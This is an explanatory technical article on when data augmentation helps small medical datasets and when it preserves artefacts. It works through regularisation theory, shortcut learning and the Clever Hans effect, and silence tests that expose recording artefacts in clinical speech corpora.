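# Data augmentation for small medical datasets: when synthetic samples help generalisation and when they reinforce dataset artefacts

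## What data augmentation is and what small medical datasets lack

Data augmentation means adding computed samples to a machine-learning model's training data, in the hope that the model will do better on cases it has never seen. Any such sample is called synthetic, whether it is a chest X-ray rotated by a few degrees or an entirely artificial row in a table of blood results. The practice is about as old as deep learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces it to LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, whose developers added nine times as many distorted images as originals to the training set and confirmed that a larger set reduces error.

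Medical researchers use augmentation because their datasets are often small. Privacy rules make it hard for hospitals to pool records, and labelling each scan takes a specialist's time. For a rare disease, researchers may have access to only a few dozen patients.

### Transforming, interpolating, generating

The simplest augmentation method alters one real sample and keeps its label. If *x* is the sample, *y* its label and *ε* a perturbation, the transformed sample is *x̃* = *x* + *ε*(*x*), with label *ỹ* = *y*. The standard medical example is rotating a slice from an MRI scan. Finetti, Roncaglia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research* that a tumour remains the same tumour when the image is rotated. The method depends on the label staying correct, and a transformation that removes the sign of disease leaves the sample with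 a false label.

Interpolation combines two real samples into a new one, *x̃* = *λx*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*x*ⱼ, where *λ* is between 0 and 1, and mixes their labels in the same proportion. The best-known version, SMOTE, combines a sample from the rarer class with one of its nearest neighbours in that class, so the new sample takes their shared label. Researchers have used it to balance groups of blood-cancer patients of unequal size. If one patient has 80 grams of haemoglobin per litre and another has 100, an artificial patient halfway between them has 90.

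A generative model uses the whole dataset to learn an approximation *P* of the distribution behind the data, then draws new samples from it, *x̃* ~ *P*(*X*), each with a matching label. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces samples from random noise, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Finetti and colleagues cite GAN-made retinal scans of rare eye diseases that doubled the size of training sets. Realism alone is a poor guide to how useful generated samples are. In *Histopathological Assessment of Myocardial Ischemia-Reperfusion Injury*, a 2026 study of damaged heart tissue, two pathologists sorted 100 real and 100 generated image patches and were right 47.3% of the time, no better than chance. Yet adding the generated patches to the training set raised the model's score only from 0.978 to 0.982 out of a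 maximum of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant, though a model with such a high score had little room to improve.

The source of the added information matters as much as the method. Bootstrapped augmentation uses a generator trained only on the dataset it is meant to enlarge. External augmentation also draws on other sources, such as another dataset, a pretrained model or expert knowledge. Wang and colleagues divide generative methods in the same way.

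### Overfitting, shortcuts and a horse

A model generalises when it performs well on cases outside its training set. With few samples and millions of adjustable parameters, it can easily overfit, learning peculiarities of the training samples that do not recur elsewhere. Augmentation can counter this by training the model on variations that should not change its prediction.

Medical models can also learn shortcuts, and a larger number of samples does not fix this. A shortcut is an artefact or other incidental cue that a model uses to predict the label because the two occur together in the training data. An artefact is a feature of the data that comes from how people collected or processed them, such as the hum of a particular recorder, and not from the patient's condition.

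Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy experiment to distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use position instead of shape. An overfitted model does badly even on new samples from the same source. A model that has learned a shortcut does well on those samples and fails only under a distribution shift, meaning a difference between its training data and the data it meets in use. Testing on a random held-out part of a dataset therefore detects overfitting but not shortcuts.

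The other common name for a shortcut, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that when Hans was shown a card with a number on it, he tapped correctly in 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 tests in which nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing as the taps reached the right number.

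Hans had done well with several questioners besides von Osten because they all gave the cue, so more demonstrations of that kind would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion. An incomplete control was nearly as bad. When Hans wore an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether the horse had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Anyone who counted them as blind tests, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner. Machine-learning researchers now use the horse's name for failures such as the one reported in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024).

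*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls these misleading associations world-induced if they exist in the world at large and sampling-induced if they arise only in the dataset. Age can create a world-induced association, since people with dementia tend to be old and a model may learn to detect an old voice. A microphone that only patients used would create a sampling-induced one. The survey adds that models often learn the wrong cue because the relevant features can be noisier than the incidental ones, which then predict the label better in the data at hand. For example, a microphone affects every recording in much the same way, while a mild disease may be audible only on some days.

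### A running example: 100 speakers, two kinds of microphone

In an invented study that later sections will return to, researchers want to detect a disease from the voice. They record 50 patients and 50 healthy controls ten times each. Most patients speak into a microphone at the clinic, while most controls use their phones.

| | Clinic microphone | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 45 | 5 |
| Controls | 5 | 45 |

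The recording channel is everything between the speaker and the stored file, including the room, microphone, gain and compression. Here the channel is an artefact that correlates with the diagnosis. A model can classify about 90 of the 100 speakers correctly without using any information about the disease, by labelling every clinic recording a patient and every phone recording a control. A large network can also memorise the remaining speakers by their voices, using speaker cues, which are features that identify the person rather than the illness.

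The usual performance measures do not show that a model relies on the microphone rule. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The rule ranks a patient above a control when the patient used the clinic microphone and the control used a phone, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Ties count half and add 0.09, for an AUC of 0.90. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged people who are ill and recall is the share of ill people whom the model flags. Both are 45 out of 50 here, so F1 is also 0.90. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model assigns a risk of 90% to clinic recordings and 10% to phone recordings, it is perfectly calibrated on these data.

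Now suppose a clinic adopts the model and records everyone on the clinic microphone, and 20 of every 100 visitors are ill. The model gives every visitor a 90% risk of being ill, although only 20% are. Because everyone gets the same score, the AUC drops to 0.5, and F1 falls to 0.33.

Even without a shortcut, each of these numbers leaves something out. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note that if every risk predicted by their example ovarian tumour model were divided by 100, the AUC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would be advised against the more extensive surgery. Of the 32 measures they examined, only F1 failed both of their main criteria. A model with the correct probabilities does not necessarily get the best F1, and F1 does not properly weigh the harm of a missed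 case against that of a false alarm. They recommend reporting AUC together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease.

### Counting patients and sites

The invented dataset contains 1,000 files, but for learning about the disease its size is much nearer 100. Statisticians have a standard correction for repeated measurements. Suppose there are *n* people with *m* recordings each, and *ρ* is the correlation between two recordings of the same person. For estimating an average, the recordings are then worth

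*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.8, the 1,000 recordings are worth about 122. Diagnosis and microphone never vary within a speaker in this study, so for them *ρ* is 1 and the answer is exactly 100. On how the disease sounds over a phone, the dataset has evidence from five patients. Ten altered copies of each recording would bring the total to 11,000 files, and there would still be five.

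Piffer, Ubaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the small data problem in medical image classification with artificial intelligence*, describe how slicing a few dozen three-dimensional scans produces thousands of two-dimensional training images. They regard this as a real enrichment, and it does add information about each patient's anatomy, but the slices still come from only a few dozen patients. They also warn that rotated and shifted copies correlate so strongly with one another that they bring only modest gains on unseen cases.

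The number of sites matters for a similar reason. Patients at one hospital share its scanners, staff and referral habits, so even a thousand of them provide only one observation of how hospitals differ. This is why an external test, on patients from a site or study that contributed no training data, is so important. Most of the literature calls this external validation.

In many published studies, readers can't tell how many people the data came from. *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review, found training sets of 28 to 7,903 participants, and six studies that gave no number. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) traced 27 of their 127 studies to one public collection of 131 photographs of lips and tongues. The collection has no patient identifiers, so nobody who uses it can make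 a patient-level split, in which all samples from one person go into either the training set or the test set. Without such a split, information about the test samples can reach the model during training, which is called leakage. Seven of the 27 studies enlarged the collection by augmentation, and one reported an external test.

"Small" has no agreed meaning. Piffer and colleagues reviewed datasets that ranged from 16 to 299,000 samples, all of which their users had considered small. The reviewers propose judging size relative to the number of parameters a model has to fit. This is sensible for overfitting but helps less with shortcuts, which, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

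### Common in training, rare in external tests

The review by Piffer and colleagues is a convenient baseline, though its literature search ended on 31 July 2022. Among its 77 studies, 69% used basic augmentation such as rotation or added noise, and 14% used GANs. Transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other images, was slightly more common at 75%. Only four studies, about 5%, explicitly reported an external test. The average AUC across the studies that gave one was 0.90, the same as the microphone rule's. Studies with augmentation reported significantly higher AUCs than those without (*p* = 0.03), but they also differed in task, method and amount of data, so the difference cannot be attributed to augmentation.

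Newer counts look similar. Goodmaker and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2025 and found augmentation in 65.4% of oral-cancer studies and external tests in 8.7%. Five of the eleven external tests used public or internet-curated images. Only 10.2% of the studies described a patient-level split, and 71.7% did not say how they had divided their data. A single reviewer did all the screening, so these percentages may be somewhat off. *AI in Histopathology Explorer for comprehensive analysis of the evolving AI landscape*, from March 2025, puts the use of augmentation in work on microscope images of tissue at 53%.

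Some researchers have begun to replace GANs with diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) covers 160 studies of generated images, of which 74.4% still used GANs and 17.5% used diffusion models. Audio has received far less attention than images, with 3.4% of the 118 rare-disease studies reviewed by Finetti and colleagues working with audio and 70.3% with images. That review excluded studies in which augmentation had failed, so it cannot show how often the technique works.

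Figures for external testing vary far more than those for augmentation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, from October 2026, found external tests in 40 of 213 studies (18.8%). Most of these studies trained a model on one public benchmark and tested it on another, for instance training on the 2020 edition of a brain-tumour challenge and testing on the 2021 edition. Few tested at several independent hospitals. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, from April 2026, reports external validation in 69 studies, 75.8% of its sample. The gap probably reflects which studies the reviewers included and what they counted as external more than any difference in practice between brain-tumour research and the rest of neuroimaging.

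## Work out what augmentation could add

Before training a model, a developer can work out what augmentation might do for a given dataset. It can help in two ways, by regularising the model (limiting overfitting) and by adding knowledge that the dataset lacks. Neither effect removes an artefact unless someone designs the augmentation to change that artefact.

### The augmented training loss

Ordinary training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise the average loss over *n* samples, (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*θ*, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ). With augmentation, the software usually applies a fresh random transformation *g* each time a sample comes up. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that this amounts to minimising

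*R̄*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ E_g [ *L*(*θ*, *g*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ]

where E_g is the average over all the transformations. The sum still runs over the same *n* samples. Each sample's loss has become an average over its altered copies, and everything augmentation does to the model comes from that averaging.

### Noise is a penalty on large weights

In linear regression with added noise, one can calculate the average exactly. The model predicts *y* as *w*·*x*, and training minimises the squared error. Add to each input a random Gaussian vector *ε* whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance *s*². If *r*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − *w*·*x*ᵢ is the error on the clean sample, the error on the noisy copy is *r*ᵢ − *w*·*ε*, and its square is

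*r*ᵢ² − 2*r*ᵢ(*w*·*ε*) + (*w*·*ε*)²

Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The last term becomes *s*²‖*w*‖², where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Summing over the *n* samples gives

Σ E[(*y*ᵢ − *w*·(*x*ᵢ + *ε*))²] = Σ (*y*ᵢ − *w*·*x*ᵢ)² + *n*·*s*²·‖*w*‖²

The right-hand side is ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. Training on an unlimited supply of noisy copies therefore gives the same model as training on the original data with one extra term in the loss. For one input with mean zero and variance 1, the penalty divides the weight by 1 + *s*², so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks the weight by 20%.

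*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extends the result to neural networks. Here, training with small noise is only approximately equivalent to penalising the squared slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs. The penalty makes the output change less between a training sample and its near neighbours. The equivalence fails when the noise is large.

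Bishop describes the effect as a trade-off between bias and variance. Variance is the part of the error that would change if the model were trained on a different set of patients, and bias is the systematic part that would remain after averaging over many sets. A flexible model trained on 50 patients has high variance, and adding noise lowers it but introduces some bias. Too much noise makes the model too smooth to detect the disease.

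### Averaging over transformations that keep the label

A rotation or a mirror image uses more specific knowledge than noise does. Chen and colleagues start from the case of exact invariance, in which a transformed sample is just as likely to occur as the original, with the same label. They call the set of all transformed versions of a sample its orbit. Let *f* be anything computed from the data, such as a loss or an estimate, and let *f̄* be its average over the orbit. Then

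Var *f*(*X*) = Var *f̄*(*X*) + E[Var_g *f*(*gX*)]

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the two terms on the right as variance across orbits and variance within them. Averaging removes the variance within orbits and leaves the expected value of *f* unchanged, so the mean squared error cannot rise. The gain depends on how much *f* varies within an orbit. Convolutional networks, for example, already respond similarly to a pattern wherever it appears in an image, but not when it is rotated, so they should learn less from shifted copies than from rotated ones.

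In one simulation, Chen and colleagues estimate 100 unknown values from one noisy measurement of each, given that the true values read the same forwards and backwards. Averaging the measurements with their mirror image halves the mean squared error, because each value appears at two mirrored positions and so has two independent measurements.

If the true values were not symmetric, the same averaging would give a wrong answer however many measurements were used. A label-changing transformation adds this kind of bias. Suppose a disease slows speech from five syllables a second to four. Speeding up a patient's recording by 25% brings it back to five, but the copy is still labelled "patient". A model trained on many such copies learns to give slow speech less weight, and adding more patients would not correct this if their recordings were sped up in the same way.

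In practice, most transformations are only approximately invariant. Chen and colleagues show that the added bias is small when the transformed data have nearly the same distribution as the originals. Suppose an estimator is unbiased without augmentation, and augmentation lowers its variance by *v*/*n* but adds a bias of *b*. As a rough rule, augmentation then helps when *b*² < *v*/*n*. The tolerable *b*² is a hundred times larger with 100 patients than with 10,000, so a small dataset can benefit from a fairly crude transformation that would harm a large one.

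Two theoretical studies give reasons to doubt that these results carry over fully to medical data, which often have many more features than patients. In *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) analyse linear models and find that popular augmentations often add a great deal of bias in regression when there are more parameters than samples. The bias does less harm in classification, because a distorted score can still fall on the right side of the threshold. It is therefore probably a bigger problem for a model that outputs a symptom score or a calibrated risk than for one that only sorts patients into two groups. In *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022) show that augmentation can increase the uncertainty of some estimates, including the measured prediction error,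 and that in certain high-dimensional problems it does not regularise at all.

### Where new information can come from

Regularisation makes better use of the patients in the dataset, but it can't supply the ones who are missing. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, set out the problem formally. A developer has a base dataset *S*_base drawn from a distribution *P*, and wants a model that works on a target distribution *Q*. In the running example, *P* includes the mixture of clinic microphones and phones, and *Q* is the clinic's future visitors, all recorded on the clinic microphone. A generator *G*, fitted to an augmentation source *S*_aug, produces synthetic samples *S̃* ~ *G*(*S*_aug). Augmentation succeeds if

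*L_Q*(*θ*_aug) < *L_Q*(*θ*_base)

where *L_Q* is the error on the target and the two *θ*s are the models trained with and without the synthetic samples. Nobody can check this inequality without labelled test data from *Q*.

In bootstrapped augmentation, the source is the base dataset, *S*_aug = *S*_base. Given that dataset, the generated samples depend only on the generator's design and its random draws, neither of which contains any measurement of *Q*. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which states that no processing of data can increase the information they hold about where they came from. If none of the 50 recorded patients has a mild form of the disease, a generator trained on them may still produce voices that sound mildly ill, but those voices will reflect its built-in assumptions about how to fill gaps, which may be wrong.

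Filling gaps smoothly can still be useful, as adding noise can. Kulynych and colleagues accept that bootstrapped augmentation may regularise by smoothing the boundary between classes, but they reject the stronger claim that it makes a dataset more representative. If *P* has too few patients from some group, or none, the generator learns that imbalance and may amplify it.

Even when *P* and *Q* are the same, the possible gain is limited. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, point out that it cannot exceed the excess risk of the model trained on real data alone, which is that model's error minus the error of the best model of the same type. If the model's error is 12% and the best model's is 10%, a perfect generator could remove at most two percentage points. The same limit applies to any change to the training set. If a paper reports a large gain from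 generated samples, the original model must therefore have been far from the best of its type.

Kua and Song also derive an upper bound on the error when generated samples are added to the training set. The bound rises with the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It falls because the training set is larger, but by at most an amount of order 1/√*n*. For 100 independent patients that is about 0.1, so the generator would have to match the real distribution to well within ten percentage points on every possible event, having seen only those 100 people. Such bounds are too loose to predict actual error rates, and Kua and Song use theirs only to explain trends. The trend still suggests modest expectations, and in their experiments ordinary transformations achieved most of the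 largest gains without a generator. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion through a different analysis, which predicts that test error first falls and then rises as the share of synthetic data grows.

External augmentation can do more, because it is not limited to the base dataset. Kulynych and colleagues cite Ktena and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on outside images, including unlabelled ones from the hospitals where the classifier would be used, and then generated extra examples of patient groups that were rare in the labelled data. Their classifiers were more consistent across demographic groups and generalised better to new sites. Kulynych and colleagues attribute this to the outside images, which contained information about *Q* that the labelled data lacked. An outside source without such information would not bring a comparable benefit, however large it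 was.

Even a simple rotation is partly external, because expert knowledge counts as an outside source. The pixels come from the base dataset, but the knowledge that a rotated tumour is still a tumour comes from the developer. Likewise, a developer who knows that the target clinic uses cheap microphones can degrade the training recordings to match. Such transformations can prepare a model for conditions absent from *P*, which a generator trained only on *P* cannot do.

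### Why an artefact survives

Suppose every sample has a label *y* and an artefact *c*, such as the microphone used to record it. If a transformation changes neither, each copy has the same pair (*c*, *y*) as its original. If every sample gets the same number of copies, the proportion of each pair in the dataset stays the same, and so does the correlation between artefact and label.

In the running example, if we code patients as +1 and controls as −1, and the clinic microphone as +1 and phones as −1, both variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is therefore the average of their product, (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. Only five patients recorded on phones and five controls recorded on the clinic microphone are exceptions to the pattern. If we use pitch shifts or short silences that leave the sound of the microphone intact to expand the dataset from 1,000 files to 10,000, 1,000 of those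 files come from the exceptions. They still come from the same ten people, and the correlation is still 0.8.

A developer could instead copy only the recordings of those ten until each had nine times as many files as each other speaker. That would bring the correlation to zero, but half of the training data would come from ten voices, which a large network can memorise. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², gives 180²/900 = 36, so the 100 speakers would count as about 36 equally weighted speakers.

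Regularisation does not prevent a model from relying on the shortcut, and can increase its reliance on it. If one feature of the voice matched the diagnosis perfectly, with +1 for every patient and −1 for every control, a linear regression on this feature and the microphone would give the voice feature a weight of 1 and the microphone a weight of 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to both inputs, the ridge formula gives weights of 0.66 and 0.22. The noise makes the voice feature less reliable during training, so the microphone becomes useful as additional evidence.

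Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that the ridge penalty with the lowest test error on data from the same source lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. Tuning the amount of noise on a random held-out set can therefore improve the score while strengthening the shortcut.

The argument also holds for whole hospitals. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) call a data source, such as a hospital or a microphone, a domain. When the training set has only a few domains, incidental features of those domains will correlate with the label by chance, and collecting more samples from the same domains does not remove the correlation. Their linear model has *D* training domains and *p* feature dimensions that vary between domains. If *D* is smaller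 than *p*, the expected extra error on new domains is at least a constant times (1 − *D*/*p*), even with unlimited samples from each training domain. With *p* = 505, the value used in their simulations, the factor for ten hospitals would be 0.98.

The same lower bound applies to models trained with generic augmentations, such as flips, which alter only features unrelated to the domain. In the simulations, generic augmentation did not improve performance on new domains with 100,000 samples. It did help with 5,000, because it stopped the model from memorising individual samples by their random noise. For small medical datasets, a better result on an external test therefore does not prove that augmentation has removed a shortcut, since augmentation may only have reduced overfitting.

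A transformation does weaken the correlation if it changes the artefact without regard to the label. Gao and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from several hospitals whose stains differ in colour. Randomly varying the stain colour raised accuracy at unseen hospitals to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods they tried. In the running example, a developer could toss a coin for each recording to decide whether to make a copy that sounds like the clinic microphone or one that sounds like a phone. Adding one such copy of every recording to the originals would halve the correlation to 0.4, and adding nine would reduce it to 0.08. These figures assume a perfect simulation. Any trace of the original microphone that survives the processing will still have a correlation of 0.8 with the diagnosis.

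Randomising everything that differs between domains is also a mistake, because some of the differences are informative. In Camelyon17, one of the three training hospitals had many more patients with later-stage cancer than the other two, so features related to stage vary by hospital but still help to identify tumours. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of removing such information when recognising birds by their calls, where background sounds give clues to the habitat. Pasting calls onto recordings from the same region gave an F1 of 37.8% on new microphones, compared with 33.7% using backgrounds from any region and 27.8% without augmentation.

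The choice of method therefore depends on what limits the model. In the table, confounding means that an artefact and the diagnosis occur together in the training data.

| What limits the model | In the running example | What augmentation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The model does much worse on new speakers than on its training speakers, even with the same mix of microphones | Noise and label-preserving transformations can help, and a bootstrapped generator may. The gain cannot exceed the model's excess risk |
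| Missing cases | The clinic will see mild cases, and nobody in the dataset has one | External augmentation can help if its source contains information about such cases. Bootstrapped augmentation cannot supply it |
| Confounding | The microphone matches the diagnosis for 90 of 100 speakers | Transformations that vary the microphone independently of the diagnosis can weaken the link. Uniform copying that leaves the microphone's sound intact keeps the correlation at 0.8 |

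## Test for recording and acquisition artefacts first

Before augmenting a dataset, a developer should test whether it contains an artefact that correlates with the diagnosis, because augmentation is unlikely to remove an artefact that nobody has identified. The tests take little effort and need only the data and any notes the collectors kept about devices, sites and file formats.

### The audit, step by step

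1. Tabulate the label against everything known about how each sample came about, such as device, site, date, operator and file format. Then work out how accurate the best rule based on this table alone would be (90% in the running example).
2. Train a model to predict the label from parts of the data that should carry no sign of the disease, such as the pauses in a recording, its first second, or a chest X-ray with the lungs covered.
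3. Train another model to predict the device or site from the data. A link between device and diagnosis does no harm if nothing in the data gives the device away.
4. Compare every score with a trivial baseline, the score of a rule that ignores the data and gives everyone the same answer.

Half the speakers in the running example are ill, so the trivial baseline is 50%. With 100 independent speakers, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points. A score of 57% from silence could therefore easily be chance, but 80% would be strong evidence of an artefact. Using the 1,000 files in the formula instead of the 100 speakers would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points and cause many false alarms. A permutation test avoids the formula by shuffling the diagnoses among the speakers, rerunning the whole procedure a few hundred times, and counting how often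 the shuffled diagnoses score as high as the real ones. The audit also needs a patient-level split.

The silence test assumes that pauses carry no sign of disease, which is only roughly true. People with dementia tend to pause for longer, and some illnesses change how a person breathes between words. Joining the pauses and cutting the result to a fixed length removes differences in pause length but not in breathing.

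### Nearly perfect accuracy from silence

The Pitt corpus, begun in the 1980s, contains recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls describing a drawing of a kitchen scene. By 2024 more than 500 papers had cited it. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* applied a silence test to one recording per participant, using the time stamps in the transcripts to separate the participant's speech from the silences. It then fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a network that had already learned general features of speech from unlabelled audio, on up to 35 seconds of each kind of input.

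For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital and on two competition datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo. The competition organisers had taken recordings from the Pitt corpus, removed steady background noise and evened out the volume. The researchers also cleaned the Pitt and Mandarin recordings in a similar way. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Input | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | ADReSS | ADReSSo |
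|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 77.7 |
| Participant's speech | 90.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 | – | – |
| Silence | 98.9 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

On the original Pitt recordings, classification was more accurate from silence than from speech. Cleaning the recordings cut accuracy on silence to 63.1%, about the same as labelling everyone a patient, since 168 of the 267 participants had Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy on the full recordings also fell, to the level of the other datasets. Cleaning hardly changed the scores on the Mandarin recordings, so the drop on Pitt is unlikely to come from damage to the speech itself.

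In another experiment the researchers trained the model only on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' voices. It still identified the participant's diagnosis in 83.1% of the Pitt recordings. The room and equipment, which interviewer and participant share, explain this result much better than the possibility that interviewers speak more slowly to people with dementia. Slower speech could explain why the same test gave 64.1% on the Mandarin data, slightly above the 59% that labelling everyone healthy would give.

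Cleaning did not remove the whole problem. On ADReSSo, a classifier using only silence still reached 61.3% accuracy, about ten points above the trivial baseline, since the two groups are nearly equal in size. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) confirms this with a different design. It used 158 recordings, eightfold cross-validation repeated with 50 random seeds, and two kinds of acoustic features. The average AUC from non-speech parts alone reached 0.66. Neither the organisers' cleaning nor the researchers' own reliably lowered the AUC, and noise reduction raised it for the wav2vec features.

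### Look at the file formats

File compression may partly explain the ADReSSo result. Sixteen of the 77 control recordings have a constant mp3 bit rate, while all other recordings have a variable one. A rule that labels those 16 as healthy and gives all the others the same score would have an AUC of about 0.60. However, the two bit-rate modes are easiest to tell apart between 14 and 16 kHz, and the classifiers received only frequencies below 8 kHz. They would have had to use a fainter trace in that range, so it is unclear how much of the 0.66 comes from compression.

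The same researchers examined 39 recordings from a memory clinic in Chile, and there a simple table is enough to expose the problem.

| Sampling rate and format | Alzheimer's | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 11,025 Hz, uncompressed | 16 | 2 |
| 44,100 Hz, AAC compression | 0 | 10 |
| 44,100 Hz, uncompressed | 0 | 1 |
| 48,000 Hz, uncompressed | 5 | 5 |

A rule that labels every 11,025 Hz file as a patient's and every other file as a control's gets 32 of the 39 right (82%), against a trivial baseline of 54%. The researchers converted all the files to the lowest sampling rate before training, yet non-speech parts still gave an AUC of up to 0.75. Recorders with a low sampling rate probably also have different microphones and electronics, and conversion doesn't remove the effects of those differences from the sound. Normalising loudness and then reducing noise brought the score close to chance on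 these recordings, although the same treatment had not reliably worked on ADReSSo.

### Dysarthria: the pauses beat the speech

Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, for example in cerebral palsy. Many developers have tested dysarthria detectors on UA-Speech and TORGO, two databases made for speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can be an advantage. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, compared seven published detection methods on speech segments and on non-speech segments. They left out one speaker at a time for testing and repeated the training with three random starting points.

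In UA-Speech, with 28 speakers, all seven methods did better on the pauses than on the speech. One standard method, a support vector machine given a few dozen numbers summarising the spectrum, scored 81% on speech and 100% on pauses. In TORGO, with 15 speakers, six of the seven did better on the pauses, and the best method scored 71.1% on speech and 100% on pauses. The exception, a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, scored 60.0% on speech and 57.8% on pauses, both close to the 53% it would get by labelling every speaker healthy.

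Schu and colleagues also estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of the recordings. In UA-Speech it averaged 3.7 decibels for controls and −7.6 for patients. This difference of 11.3 decibels means that the noise, relative to the speech, was about 13 times as powerful in the patients' recordings. In TORGO the difference was 6.1 decibels, a factor of about four. Some of this could come from the illness, because people with dysarthria may speak quietly. If a technician then turned up the gain to compensate, the hiss in the pauses would depend on the diagnosis. A model that relied on that hiss would still fail in any clinic where nobody adjusts the gain in the same way.

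A frozen wav2vec 2.0 was the least sensitive to the recording conditions. The researchers left its weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on top. On UA-Speech, it scored 58.3% on pauses but only 54.8% on speech, so it had avoided the artefact without learning to detect dysarthria.

### Five more corpora, and how much their results can bear

In *All I Hear is Noise?* (September 2026), Jouaiti and Ma extended the silence test to five corpora: TORGO, DAIC-WOZ (interviews about depression), Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL (both Parkinson's disease), and UCLASS (stuttering). UCLASS has no healthy speakers, so there they predicted the recording location instead. They trained the same type of classifier on the full recording, on its first second and on the joined-up silences, each with and without noise removal, using three feature sets.

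The table shows the range of weighted F1 over the three feature sets. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. The numbers of test speakers follow from the paper's 80/20 split of speakers.

| Corpus | Test speakers, about | Full recording | First second | Silence | Silence after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 3 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
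| DAIC-WOZ | 55 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |
| Neurovoz | 22 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | 7 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |
| UCLASS (site) | 26 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.61–0.66 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that shortcut learning may be a general problem in clinical speech research. They may well be right, but the evidence is much stronger from some corpora than from others.

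The depression result is unreliable because none of the inputs, including the full interview, clearly beats a rule that ignores the audio. Of the 275 people in DAIC-WOZ, 209 are not depressed. A rule that always answers "not depressed" has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 1 for that class, so its F1 is 0.86 for that class and 0 for the depressed class. The average weighted by class size is 0.66. The scores in the table lie between 0.60 and 0.75, and with about 55 test speakers the standard error is around 0.06. Oddly, one second of audio and an entire interview also gave scores within 0.01 of each other for all three feature sets, both before and after noise removal. Perhaps the classifier was making little use of the sound.

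On TORGO, one speaker accounts for about a third of the test set, so the ranking of the conditions could change completely with a different split. The finding that silence predicts the diagnosis still holds, because Schu and colleagues had found the same thing when they tested all 15 speakers in turn.

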